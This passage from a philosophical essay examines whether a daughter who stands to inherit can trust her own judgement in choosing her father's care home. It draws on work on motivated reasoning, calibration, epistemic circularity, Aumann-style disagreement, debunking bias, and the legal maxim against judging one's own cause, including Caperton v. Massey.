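Here P is the person's own credence and PR is the objective probability. If her credence in q is x, and the objective probability of q when she has that credence is y, then her credence should be y. The rule is based on the widely accepted principle that credences should match known chances. For example, someone who knows that a bent coin has a 60% chance of landing heads should be 60% confident that it will.

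Suppose people in the daughter's position are right 60% of the time when they are 90% sure. She should lower her credence that the cheaper home is equally good from 0.9 to 0.6. If she started from an even chance, she had been treating what she saw on her visits as nine times as probable in an equally good home as in a worse one. She should now treat it as only 1.5 times as probable. She would still think the cheaper home is more likely than not to be equally good, but whether that is enough reason to move her father there is a separate question.

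Her visits still matter, because they led to the confidence of 0.9 that she looked up on the curve. If they had left her at 0.7, she might have read 0.55 off it. Ana could follow this rule too, since she needs to know only her own confidence and how often people in her position are right.

If the daughter isn't sure how often people like her are right, she can average the possibilities. If she thinks 60% and 80% are equally likely, she should be 70% confident. She shouldn't then correct the 70% in the same way, because the curve describes the confidence people reach by looking at care homes, before they adjust for bias.

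The rule can also make someone more confident. A daughter who dreads putting her father "somewhere cheap" might give the cheaper home only a 30% chance of being as good. If homes that people with that fear rate at 30% turn out to be as good half the time, she should raise her estimate to 50%. Just telling her to be humbler would not have corrected this error.

*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, a draft Schoenfield prepared for a workshop in 2025, sets out a difficulty for theories like this. On the standard Bayesian view, people should respond to new evidence as they would have planned to before they had it. Before take-off, a pilot would say that certain gauge readings make it very likely that she has enough fuel, and that the state of her brain during the flight doesn't change how likely it is. So if she gets those readings, the Bayesian view implies that she should stick to her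 plan and ignore the warning about hypoxia.

Bayesians can handle doubts about eyesight without this difficulty. Suppose you are 80% sure that the wall in the next room is red. It looks red when you go in, but you then learn that your colour vision is no better than chance. You should go back to 80%, as if you had never looked. Schoenfield argues that doubts about reasoning can't coherently be treated the same way if they are doubts about what the evidence supports. The standard view assumes that the pilot's starting credences already settle what any reading would support, but the warning matters only if she has to work that out by reasoning. Schoenfield suggests that we keep comparing reasoning to an instrument but stop treating the pilot's doubt as a doubt about what is rational.

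Roush's rule faces some of the same objections, because the daughter has to treat her 0.9 as an instrument reading and not go back to the facts behind it. This is a serious problem for a theory of ideal reasoners. It is less worrying for the daughter, because she only worked out on the day, when she already knew the prices, what a friendly receptionist and a quiet lounge would show.

### People like her

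Nobody has measured how often people who stand to inherit are right about care homes, so the 60% is invented. But even with good records, the daughter would have to decide which group's records to use. She is choosing a care home, and she is also an heir, an accountant and someone who took two days off work for the visits. Suppose that, when they are 90% sure, people choosing a care home are right 80% of the time, heirs 60% and accountants 85%. Her credence could be any of these figures, depending on which group she picks.

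If she judges her reliability by the record of everyone who chooses a care home, she may miss how an inheritance affects judgement, because most of them may have no inheritance at stake. But if she makes the group too narrow, it will contain only her, and she has no record of her own to consult.

Qiao found that having a stake in the answer had much less effect on people who weighed competing explanations. If the daughter does this, she may need only a small correction. But she can't tell whether she does by asking herself how fair she was to the expensive home, because her answer would depend on the same reasoning she has cause to distrust.

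She also has a motive to choose a comparison group that flatters her. The unions and school boards in Pennsylvania each compared themselves with districts that supported their own side, and she could likewise choose to compare herself with accountants. Her brother might prefer to compare her with daughters who asked for the price lists before visiting. But he may have his own reasons for wanting the expensive home, so he isn't necessarily a better judge of which group to use.

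The group should be people with a stake like hers, because her stake raised the doubt. It shouldn't be "people who compared the homes fairly", because nobody can put her in that group without first deciding that she was fair. Her experience as an accountant should count only for questions about money. Ideally, someone who doesn't know which home she prefers would choose the group before seeing how often each group is right.

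The group should also include only people who reached the same conclusion she did. Heirs who are 90% sure that the cheaper home is as good may be right 60% of the time, while heirs who are 90% sure that it is worse may be right 95% of the time. Combining them would overstate the first group's reliability and understate the second's.

Even "right 60% of the time" can mislead the daughter, because it covers all of heirs' judgements and she needs to know how often they are right when they approve the cheaper home. Suppose that only 30 of every 100 cheaper homes are as good as the alternative, and that heirs judge good and bad homes correctly 60% of the time. They will recognise 18 of the 30 good ones, but will also wrongly approve 28 of the other 70. Of the 46 homes they approve, only 18, or 39%, are as good as the alternative.

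### From "bias is common" to "my belief is unjustified"

If motivated reasoning is common, perhaps nobody needs a comparison group to have reason to doubt that many of their beliefs are justified. Carter and McKenna argue in *Skepticism Motivated* (2020) that motivated reasoning can make a belief unjustified even when the belief is true and the person has excellent evidence for it.

Carter and McKenna describe a student named Tim who accepts whatever the people around him approve of. He believes that human activity is warming the planet because he grew up in a household that praised sound climate science. He would have believed the opposite just as readily if his household had dismissed climate science. They say that Tim has good reasons for his belief but doesn't hold it in the right way, since he accepts those reasons only because people around him do.

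One reply is that Tim is deferring to recognised authorities, which is usually sensible. Carter and McKenna agree that it is sensible to defer to people because they are likely to know. But research suggests that Americans often decide who counts as an expert by whether that person shares their values. In a 2011 study by Dan Kahan and colleagues, 78% of people on the political left thought most scientists agreed that global temperatures were rising, compared with 19% on the right. But only 20% of people on the left thought most scientists agreed that nuclear waste could be buried safely, compared with 37% on the right. The US National Academy of Sciences had reported a scientific consensus on both points, so trusting one's own side works for some questions but not others.

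Another reply is that Tim at least believes in climate change because of the evidence, unlike a racist juror who hears convincing testimony but convicts the defendant because of his ethnicity. Carter and McKenna answer with the example of Rae, who trusts only French mapmakers. She dismisses evidence in an Italian's work, then accepts the same evidence later that day because a Frenchman wrote it. Her belief now rests on good evidence, but she would have rejected that evidence if its author hadn't been French.

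The argument is convincing about Rae, and it would apply to the daughter if she trusted a reviewer who praised the cheaper home but would have dismissed the same reviewer for praising the expensive one. But it doesn't show that most people are like Rae. A wish can make someone slightly less critical of a good argument without determining whether she accepts any argument at all, and most experiments that separate wishes from earlier beliefs have found fairly small effects. Carter and McKenna also rely on the disputed finding that politically knowledgeable people are more biased.

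Carter and McKenna discuss a more careful student, Diane, who believes in climate change because the evidence seems good to her and not because her family approves. She then reads the research on motivated reasoning and on how little people know about their own thinking, and decides it is quite possible, perhaps even likely, that she believes what suits her politics. Carter and McKenna don't insist that this makes her belief unjustified, but they note that it would on the philosopher Michael Bergmann's account, which says a person loses her justification for a belief if she thinks something counts against its reliability.

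Awkwardly, that account implies that Diane would lose her justification by taking the research seriously, while her roommate would keep hers if she read the same research and decided that it applied only to other people. The bias blind spot is common, so many people would keep their justification by failing to notice their own bias.

Katia Vavova's principle is that people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Lacking proof that they are reliable isn't enough. Whiting notes that evidence of bias is so widespread that, without some such limit, it could threaten knowledge on almost every subject. Christensen likewise thinks that people should respond to strong evidence of their own unreliability, but don't first have to prove, without relying on their own thinking, that it is reliable.

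How much Diane or the daughter should lower her confidence depends on how many people are biased and how much less accurate the bias makes them. Suppose that three quarters of heirs are biased, and that biased heirs who are 90% sure are right only half the time, while unbiased ones are right 90% of the time. Overall, heirs who are 90% sure will be right 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9). If only one in five were biased, the figure would be 82%, and the daughter would need to lower her confidence much less. If biased heirs were right 85% of the time, she would hardly need to lower it, even if nearly everyone in her position was biased.

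Diane can also look up what climate scientists have concluded, and their conclusion doesn't depend on how she weighed the evidence. If she bases her belief on that conclusion, she can remain confident even if politics first attracted her to the belief. The daughter can check some facts in a similar way, such as how many staff work at night. But she can't look up whether her father would be happy there, so her confidence that he would be comes almost entirely from her own judgement.

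## Can you establish by your own reasoning that you are rational enough?

Suppose the daughter's brother asks why he should trust her judgement of the homes. She tells him that she has read about motivated reasoning, thought hard about how the inheritance might have affected her, and concluded that she is rational enough to make the choice. She means it, but there is a circle in her reasoning:

1. She can rely on her verdict about the homes only if she has reason to think she judged them reliably.
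2. To decide whether she judged them reliably, she has to use her own reasoning.
3. The inheritance is a reason to distrust her reasoning whenever one answer would suit her better than another.
4. "I judged the homes reliably" is an answer that suits her, because it lets her keep her verdict and the money that comes with it.
5. She therefore has the same reason to distrust her judgement of herself as her judgement of the homes, and she can't use one to vouch for the other.

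The fourth step is easy to miss, because she has no obvious stake in judging herself rational. But if she decided that the inheritance had swayed her, she might have to choose the expensive home or let her brother decide, and she would have to think less of herself as a daughter.

Some philosophers reject the first step, and the second is false if she can get evidence about her reliability from somewhere else.

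### Checking a gauge against itself

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, since he will say yes either way. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, showed that people are in much the same position with their own senses. Suppose someone collects a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, finds that 97% were true, and concludes that the senses are reliable. To check one of those beliefs, such as that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, she has to look for herself, look at a photograph or read some instrument, so at some point she relies on her senses to show that the senses are reliable.

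Using your own reasoning to establish that you are rational enough involves epistemic circularity, which means relying on a faculty or method to show that that same one is reliable. Unlike an ordinary circular argument, an epistemically circular one doesn't include its conclusion among its premises. Alston thought it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning, like the senses, can't be shown to be reliable without this kind of circularity.

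He nevertheless held that such an argument can justify its conclusion. On the kind of view he favours, someone who seems to see a tree is justified in believing there is one, as long as she has no overriding reason to think otherwise. She doesn't first need a justified belief that her eyesight is reliable. If she did, she would presumably also need a justified belief about whatever supported that one, and so on for ever. She can therefore be justified in believing the premises before she reaches the conclusion. But the argument can't persuade someone who really doubts her senses, because she will doubt the premises too.

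The philosopher Jonathan Vogel thought views like this made knowledge too easy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes his example of Roxanne, whose car has a reliable petrol gauge that she has never checked. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She combines this belief with her observation that the gauge reads "full", and concludes that the gauge is right this time. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable, a way of reasoning that philosophers call bootstrapping. Each step uses a reliable method, so if knowledge requires only reliable methods, she now knows that her gauge works, even though she seems to have learned nothing about it.

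Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* objects to "no-lose" investigations, which can support a claim but could never have undermined it. If Roxanne's gauge had been stuck at "full", she would have recorded the same perfect score. Sam, the detective who works late, ran much the same kind of check when he compared his conclusions about his cases with his own beliefs about who did it.

The philosopher Stewart Cohen showed that the problem is hard to avoid. If people can gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable, Roxanne can learn too easily that her gauge works. If they must first know that the source is reliable, they have to learn this from a second source, which they must already know to be reliable. Ancient sceptics used a version of this reasoning, now called the problem of the criterion, to argue that nobody knows anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy,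 no solution is completely satisfactory.

### An ordinary circle and a worse one

Everyone relies on their senses, memory and reasoning without independent proof that these work. The philosopher Crispin Wright argues that people are entitled to do so, and that refusing would lead only to "cognitive paralysis". Critics reply that this shows only that trusting our faculties is practical, not that they are reliable. Whoever is right, neither the daughter nor her brother can prove that their own reasoning works without using it, so this circularity gives him no reason to trust her less than he trusts himself.

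The circularity is worse in the inheritance case because the inheritance gives the daughter a positive reason to doubt one particular piece of her reasoning. Someone who has reason to think her colour vision is faulty can't restore her trust in it by using that same vision to confirm that a tomato is red. Alston's defence probably won't help the daughter, because it covers people who have no overriding reason for doubt, and she may well have one.

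The fact that nobody can prove their own rationality therefore doesn't excuse her. Her brother wants to know whether her reasoning worked this time, when she had money at stake. He isn't asking her to prove that human reasoning works.

The daughter's own reasoning could still give her some information about how reliable it is. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) defends, with qualifications, the view that using a doubtful source to learn about its own reliability is no worse than using it to learn about anything else. If her brother can't trust what she says about the homes, he can't trust what she says about herself either, but he may have no more reason to doubt her about herself than about the homes.

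*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* distinguishes three cases. Using a crystal ball to confirm that crystal balls work is foolish, and believing that a witness is reliable just because he says so is dogmatic. But if the witness has given a lot of testimony, it can be reasonable to judge his reliability by examining that testimony critically. He could fail this test, since a long story can contradict itself.

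The daughter could test herself in this way by rereading the notes from her visits. If she found that she had criticised the expensive home for a small room but called an equally small one in the cheaper home "cosy", she would have caught herself using a double standard. She would learn less from finding no contradictions, because she chose what to write down.

### Why honest people shouldn't agree to disagree

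She could also listen to her brother, who thinks the cheaper home is worse. His opinion didn't come from her reasoning, and in theory it should affect her a great deal. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people update their beliefs as Bayesians and would believe the same thing given the same information, their opinions must be identical once those opinions are common knowledge. This means that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

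*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) gives the example of John and Mary, who look out of different windows and see the same car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. They don't have to discuss their reasons, because John's opinion already sums up what he saw and what he knows about cars. Mary has no good reason to give her own glimpse more weight just because it was hers. If she has better eyesight, both of them should give more weight to what she saw.

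The proof uses a thought experiment. Suppose it is common knowledge that John thinks the car is X years old and Mary thinks it is Y years old, and then each forgets everything except that fact. John would still say X, because he knows that the information he forgot led him to X. Mary would still say Y for the same reason. But they now have the same information, so by assumption they must have the same opinion, and X equals Y.

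If John and Mary keep exchanging estimates, Mary shouldn't be able to predict whether John's next estimate will be higher or lower than the one she has just given. Suppose he says six years and she says three. If she can safely predict that his next estimate will be more than three, he isn't making full use of the information in her estimate. In real arguments, people can usually predict this very easily.

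The result holds even for imperfect reasoners. Cowen and Hanson cite versions for people who are only fairly sure of each other's opinions or who have limited computing power. It also applies to people with many biases if each has a "rational core" that treats the rest of the mind as a good chief executive treats reports from unreliable employees. But it does require people to have the same prior, which is what someone would believe without any of the information that distinguishes her from other people. Two people with different priors can disagree forever without either making a mistake in logic.

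Philosophers and economists disagree about which priors are rational, so Cowen and Hanson ask whether disagreements are honest, meaning whether people meet the standards of rationality they apply to others. They conclude that people mostly don't. DNA couldn't store an opinion on every subject people argue about, but people could easily be born with a tendency to think they reason better than others. Each opinion also depends partly on chance, such as a person's mood when she first heard about the subject. If everyone trusts her own reasoning more than other people's, these chance differences will persist as disagreements.

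Cowen and Hanson call such starting points self-favouring priors. With such a prior, John believes that he reasons better than Mary, but that if he had been Mary, Mary would reason better. This is odd, because being John rather than Mary has no bearing on who is right about the car. People also disapprove of this pattern in others, for example when a school administrator favours his own son for an award. So most disagreements are dishonest by the standards of the people who disagree, though self-deception usually keeps them from noticing.

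### Counting the meta-rational

Cowen and Hanson call someone meta-rational if she honestly seeks the truth, forms her opinions as if she understood this theory, and meets the standards most people uphold, including the one against self-favouring priors. Two people who recognised each other as meta-rational might still disagree about values, but they would no longer disagree about which of them reasons better, or about anything that depended on it.

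To estimate how many there are, suppose that a fraction f of N people are meta-rational, and that each person has C conversations long enough for two meta-rational people to recognise each other. Each conversation involves two people, so there are CN/2 conversations. Both people will be meta-rational in a fraction f² of them, which gives an expected

f²CN/2

pairs who no longer disagree. With two billion people, one in ten thousand of them meta-rational, and 100 long conversations each, this comes to 1,000 pairs. With two million academics and 1,000 conversations each, it comes to 10.

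Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, except perhaps among cult members or devoted fans, whose agreement has another explanation. They conclude that very few people are meta-rational, unless meta-rational people can't recognise each other, and that nobody has much reason to believe they are meta-rational themselves.

The formula is right, but the missing pairs are weaker evidence than they seem. A thousand pairs among two billion people would include only one person in a million, so two economists could easily never hear of one. Suppose they would hear of a pair only if at least one person in 1,000 belonged to one. If a fraction f of people are meta-rational and everyone has 100 conversations, a person's chance of belonging to a pair is about 100f², which reaches one in 1,000 when f is about one in 300. The missing pairs therefore suggest that fewer than one person in 300 is meta-rational,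 but they don't show whether the fraction is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

Meta-rational people would also find it hard to recognise each other. Suppose one of them meets someone who takes her opinions seriously and gives up his own when he should. Only one person in 10,000 is meta-rational, but perhaps one in 100 of the rest would seem the same because they are polite or tired of arguing. There would be about 100 of these people for every meta-rational one, so the chance that he is meta-rational would be about 1%. Cowen and Hanson reply that a long enough conversation should reveal the difference, because a meta-rational person's changes of mind would be unpredictable in the way the theory requires, but few people could detect that just by listening.

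The assumption of common priors is the most disputed. Cowen and Hanson argue that someone who learns that an arbitrary process gave her an unusual prior has little reason to keep it, just as she would want to correct a belief that a memory error had suddenly changed. This is convincing when the prior is "I reason better than my brother", but less so when two people grew up to weigh the same evidence differently and neither way is obviously a mistake. The daughter and her brother might also disagree about whether safety or company matters more in old age, and that disagreement can be honest because it is about values.

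Even if requiring common priors is too demanding, the daughter's feeling that she is more clear-headed than her brother is weak evidence that she is, because he probably feels the same about himself. Cowen and Hanson suggest that people look for signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, strong emotion and an unwillingness to consider opposing arguments, and disagree only with those who show more of these signs than they do themselves. But they warn that self-deceivers could choose whichever signs suit them. The daughter might choose strong emotion, since her brother gets upset whenever they discuss their disagreement, while he might choose self-interest, since she is the one who inherits.

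### What it takes to discount someone for bias

If the daughter decides that guilt about living far away has biased her brother, she can discount his opinion and remain almost as sure as before. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, calls this debunking and examines four ways of justifying it.

A person might reason that she is right, so her critic must be wrong, and that since he is as clever and well informed as she is, he must be biased. Anyone could dismiss even the most expert critic this way, so it can't be a good argument.

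She might instead have evidence so strong that only a biased person could resist it. Some members of the Flat Earth Society know about photographs of the earth from space and still don't accept that it is round. But most disputes, including this one, lack evidence that strong.

She might point to something that is known to bias people. Ballantyne borrows an example from Christensen, in which you are at a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that yours is right. But you would have less reason to discount it if he were a professional music judge who had trained himself not to favour his own students. So before discounting his opinion, you also need to check for anything that might make him more reliable.

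Finally, she might argue that one of them must be biased and that she is not, so he must be. The philosopher Richard Fumerton reasons roughly like this when he disagrees with colleagues, because he thinks he has more self-knowledge than many of them. He admits that he risks sounding "like a bit of a jerk".

Ballantyne argues that only the last two methods could work widely, and that research on the bias blind spot makes both hard to use. To exempt herself, the daughter needs a reason to think she is unbiased, and she can't get one from introspection, just as the pilot who may be short of oxygen needs an oxygen detector. Ballantyne describes an early experiment in which two scientists sat in a chamber at very low air pressure. Onlookers let air back in when they saw that the men were blue and could hardly stand. One of the two then complained that "some bastard has turned tap" in a note that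 was barely legible.

Trying to correct for the bias isn't enough either. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argue that correction works only if people know the bias is there, understand how it works, are motivated enough to correct it and are able to control it. They are pessimistic about how often anyone, including trained psychologists, meets all four conditions.

Someone who points out a biasing influence on another person may be subject to the same influence. People also sometimes overestimate how biased others are, and they tend to explain other people's behaviour by their character even when the situation explains it better. They rarely look for reasons to trust an opponent more.

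By these standards, the brother has a better case against the daughter than she has against him. He can read their father's will instead of guessing at her feelings, and experiments in which people were assigned a side show that a stake can shift a sincere judgement. Her theory about his guilt is mostly a guess. But his case doesn't show that he is unbiased. The expensive home would ease his conscience and cost him nothing, since he won't inherit.

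Ballantyne concludes that people should often be less confident about controversial matters, because they can't discount as many of their opponents as they would like. This seems right, but the research shows only how people judge bias on average, and part of the blind spot may come from how researchers word their questions. The research gives the daughter a reason not to assume she is an exception, but she can't use it to work out how biased she is.

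### The case for trusting oneself

The philosopher Richard Foley argues that some trust in oneself is unavoidable, because any investigation of one's own faculties has to use them. The daughter followed a description of the lawsuit experiment, saw that she was in a similar position, and concluded that she might be biased. If she trusted none of her reasoning, she would have to distrust that conclusion too, and would then have no reason to doubt herself.

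The argument for doubt can therefore support only limited doubt, but that is enough to call her verdict into question. She gained nothing by accepting the results of the lawsuit experiment and would have preferred them not to apply to her, so she can trust her reasoning about the experiment while distrusting her reasoning about the homes.

Foley also thinks that self-trust gives people a reason to trust others. If the daughter relies on her own faculties without proof that they are reliable, she can hardly demand such proof before trusting her brother, whose faculties are much like hers.

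Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, objects to the advice that people should assume they reason no better than others. He takes it to mean that people who think they reason well should judge their reliability by the average for everyone who thinks so, and ignore whatever sets them apart. He argues that the same rule would give absurd results about dreaming. Suppose people always believe they are awake, but are asleep a third of the time. By this rule, you should now think there is a one in three chance that you are asleep. But being awake gives you evidence that you are awake, even though a dreamer might claim to have it too.

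In the same way, someone who has studied probability and practised making forecasts knows something relevant about her own reasoning, and she would be wrong to ignore it. A crank could say the same, but that isn't a good objection, because cranks can misuse any rule. Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone follows the modest rule consistently. When he asked one defender why he didn't believe in God, as most people do, the man just said no, and so relied on his own judgement about when to trust his own judgement.

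This is a good objection to telling everyone to be equally modest, but it doesn't help the daughter much. Being awake usually differs from dreaming in ways that an awake person can notice, while a biased judgement can feel exactly like a fair one. And if she must consider everything she knows about herself, she can't leave out the inheritance.

Yudkowsky accepts that people should sometimes defer. He once spent about two months writing a script for teaching people not to be swayed by money or effort they had already spent. A colleague had advised him to improvise a lesson with volunteers and see what happened. She understood his reasons and still disagreed, but he trusted his own judgement over hers, and the script failed. The failure led him to conclude that he was no better than she was at telling which of them was thinking more clearly, and he became more hesitant to disagree with her.

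The philosopher Robert Pasnau instead defends self-trust by arguing that people value it for its own sake. He thinks the evidence alone may often require people to suspend judgement when someone equally reliable disagrees with them. But they would lose something worthwhile if they always did, so standing by their beliefs may be better, all things considered. This is plausible for a philosopher defending a disputed theory, but less so for the daughter, because she would enjoy the benefits of trusting herself while her father would suffer if she was wrong.

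### Evidence from outside the circle

Roxanne could check whether her gauge works by putting a dipstick in the tank. This is a better test than reading the gauge again because the gauge doesn't affect the dipstick's reading, so the two could differ.

The daughter could do something similar by making predictions that other people can check. She might write down in advance how likely it is that the inspectors' next report will criticise the cheaper home's night staffing, or that two carers will be on duty when her brother visits unannounced at midnight. He could then score her estimates against what happened.

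A common way to score a prediction is to count the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract that number from the predicted probability, and square the result. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. If such events happen only 60% of the time, she will average 0.33 by saying 0.9, but 0.24 by saying 0.6. She therefore gets her best average score by giving the true probability, not by sounding more confident.

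A few predictions won't reliably show whether she is well calibrated. Suppose her brother thinks that the predictions she gives a probability of 0.9 are equally likely to be right 90% of the time or only 60% of the time. If she gets nine out of ten such predictions right, and they are independent, he should be about 91% sure that she is well calibrated, because that result is 9.6 times as probable at the 90% rate as at the 60% rate. If she gets eight right, he should be only about 62% sure. If she gets six right, he should be about 96% sure that she isn't well calibrated.

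Detecting a smaller bias would take many more predictions. If he were trying to tell whether she was right 90% or 80% of the time, nine correct answers out of ten would make him only about 59% sure that it was 90%. She may have to choose a home by Friday, which leaves no time for 100 predictions.

She also shouldn't choose the predictions herself, because she may pick questions that are easy or have little to do with the money. Her brother, or ideally someone with no interest in either home, should choose questions on which she would like one answer to be true. Her record at work can't replace this test, because she has no stake in most of those judgements. The answers should be matters of fact, such as the number of carers on duty, because a question like "Do the residents seem content?" would need someone's judgement to score it.

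She might also be more careful when she knows someone will score her predictions. A good record would then show that she can judge the homes fairly when someone is checking, but not that she judged them fairly on her first visits. If the record was bad, she could explain it away, as Don did with the referees' comments, by saying the inspectors were too strict or the midnight visit was on an unusual night. It would help if she and her brother agreed beforehand on what would count as a wrong prediction.

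She would still need her own reasoning to understand the score, but anyone who checks their own reasoning has to rely on it. The inheritance gives her no particular reason to doubt that she can count correct answers, though it gives her more reason to doubt her judgement of what those answers mean for her father. She might correctly predict the staffing, the inspections and even the number of residents who leave, and still be wrong about whether he would be lonely there.

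## Should someone with a stake decide for others when it seems right to them?

The daughter can't tell by reflection whether the inheritance has swayed her, and she doesn't have time to score enough of her predictions to find out. Her father still needs somewhere to live. Suppose she thinks it over honestly, and it seems to her that he will do better if she chooses than if her brother or a social worker does. The old legal principle that nobody should be the judge in their own cause implies that she shouldn't act on that judgement.

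### Locke and Madison

John Locke, in *The Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), used the maxim to explain why people need governments. He imagined people living without one, each free to punish anyone who did wrong. He expected readers to object that self-love would make people too lenient with themselves and their friends, while anger and revenge would make them too harsh with everyone else. Locke agreed, writing that a man unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly be just enough to condemn himself for it.

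But Locke made the same objection to absolute monarchy as a remedy. Monarchs "are but men", and one who answers to nobody judges every dispute he has with his subjects. Locke thought people would be better off with no government than under such a monarch, because they wouldn't have to submit to someone else's unjust will, and anyone who judged badly would have to answer for it. The daughter is closer to Locke's monarch than to his ungoverned neighbours, since her father can't overrule her.

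James Madison wrote in *The Federalist 10* (1787) that a man shouldn't judge his own cause because "his interest would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably ..." He treated bias as certain and corruption as only likely, so the rule covers honest people as well as dishonest ones. It would still apply to the daughter if she proved that she was sincere.

In defending the proposed American constitution, Madison argued that groups are even less fit than individuals to judge their own cases. When a legislature votes on a law about debts, the creditors and debtors in it are voting on their own case. A majority that overtaxes a minority saves a shilling of its own with every extra shilling it takes. Madison didn't expect wise statesmen to solve this, because they won't always be in office. He also thought that people's opinions and passions will influence each other as long as their reason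 is connected to their self-love. He concluded that a constitution has to limit the harm that self-interested groups can do, because it can't remove the causes.

### A judge who looked for bias and found none

In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the US Supreme Court had to apply the maxim that no one should judge their own case to a judge who had examined his own motives and found nothing wrong with them. A West Virginia jury had ordered the coal company Massey to pay Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million, partly for fraud. Before the appeal, the state held an election for a seat on the court that would hear it. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer, Brent Benjamin, win the seat, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won with 53.3% of the vote and later joined the 3–2 majority that overturned the award.

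Caperton asked Benjamin three times to step aside, and he refused each time. Two of his colleagues withdrew before the court heard the case again. One had been on holiday on the French Riviera with Blankenship, and the other had publicly criticised Blankenship's part in the election. Benjamin, by then acting chief justice, chose their replacements. The court again overturned the award by three votes to two.

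In four separate opinions, Benjamin explained that nobody had given him objective evidence that he was biased. The Supreme Court accepted that he had searched his motives thoroughly and didn't decide whether he was biased, but it ruled five to four that he should have stepped aside. A judge's inquiry into his own motives is difficult and often private, so other people can't easily review it, and he may misread those motives. The Court therefore applied an objective test of whether the situation would tempt an average judge to be unfair. It considered how large Blankenship's spending was compared with everyone else's, how much it seemed to have affected the election, and whether people could foresee at the time that Benjamin would hear the appeal.

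Benjamin argued that he owed his victory mainly to his own campaign's message and to a disastrous speech by his opponent. He may have been right, but a winner would also like to believe that, and the Court pointed out that the only person establishing the facts was the one accused of bias. The Court didn't require Caperton to prove that the money had decided the election.

The Court relied on earlier cases in which the stake was small or wasn't financial. In 1927 it had ruled against a village mayor who tried people for possessing alcohol and earned extra pay only when he convicted them. It conceded that many mayors wouldn't let $12 a case influence them. In a later case the fines went to the town, but the mayor's responsibility for the town's finances was enough to disqualify him. In another, a judge with no money at stake had brought the charges himself before trying the accused.

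A test like this addresses only whether someone may decide. Caperton's award may have deserved to fail on appeal, and Benjamin may have been fair. The Court said that its standard can exclude judges who have no actual bias. If the daughter's brother used it, he wouldn't have to prove that she was greedy, only that the inheritance would tempt an average person in her position, which is easy to show.

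The dissenting justices thought the new standard was too vague. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that it didn't tell judges when to withdraw, and Justice Antonin Scalia expected litigants to use it to get rid of judges they disliked. These objections are partly right. The majority said the facts before it were extreme, and the Court had earlier dismissed some interests as too remote to matter. Nearly everyone who looks after an elderly parent has some stake in the arrangements, even if it is only their free time. If any stake disqualified them, hardly any relative could decide anything.

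### What the maxim costs

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule calls the maxim in his title, "no one should be judge in his own cause", a misleading half-truth. American institutions often break it. Legislators set their own pay, and in many states they draw the districts that elect them. Federal judges rule on laws about judges' salaries. A judge accused of bias usually decides whether the accusation justifies removing her from the case.

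Sometimes nobody impartial is available. Many reformers want independent commissions to draw electoral districts, but Arizona's governor and state senate dismissed the head of one such commission, whom the governor accused of favouring the other party. Taking a decision away from someone with a stake may just give it to someone else with a stake. In extreme cases, courts apply a "rule of necessity", which lets judges hear a case when virtually every available judge has the same interest in it and nobody could hear it otherwise (Bayer, 2007, *The Rule of Necessity*).

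Even when an impartial person exists, she may cost too much or know too little. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, players call their own lines because the organisers can't afford referees for every match. This works for a while because a player who cheats can expect her opponent to do the same, but Vermeule says the calls become more self-serving as the match goes on. In government, the people who know most about an industry often have close ties to it. People with a stake in a decision also have the strongest reason to learn about it.

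Vermeule also describes how barring people from decisions in which they have a stake can reduce independence and speed. When the framers of the American constitution debated legislators' pay, Madison thought it indecent for legislators to set their own, but he also opposed letting the states pay them, because the states could then control them. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon traitors, even though a president might use it to protect his friends, because a quick offer of pardon can end a rebellion before a legislature can assemble.

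The daughter's family faces a trade-off between impartiality and knowledge. Suppose a social worker with no stake, who has met the father for an hour, would choose the right home 70% of the time. The daughter has known him all her life and would choose correctly 80% of the time, even with her bias. If only the number of mistakes mattered, she should decide. But suppose all of her mistakes would put him in a cheaper home that doesn't suit him, while the social worker's would be split evenly between the cheaper home and the expensive one. In 100 such cases, the daughter would wrongly choose the cheaper home 20 times, and the social worker would wrongly choose each home 15 times. If wrongly choosing the cheaper home is more than three times as bad as wrongly choosing the expensive one, the social worker is the better choice despite making more mistakes overall.

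Vermeule is right that pointing out a stake doesn't end the argument. But his denial that the maxim is even a presumption seems too strong, because the experiments on lawyers and advisers give some reason to expect bias whenever people know which answer would suit their side. He is also writing for people who design institutions, who can weigh an official's expertise against her likely bias without being that official. If the daughter did the weighing herself, her motive to underrate her bias would also be a motive to overrate her knowledge of her father.

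### Knowing best and being in charge

Now suppose everyone could see that the daughter was the best judge of the two homes. The political philosopher David Estlund would say that this still doesn't entitle her to decide. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he accepts that some people know better than others what ought to happen, but he says that concluding they should therefore have power over everyone else is the "expert/boss fallacy". As he puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" An argument from knowledge to authority needs a further premise that connects the two.

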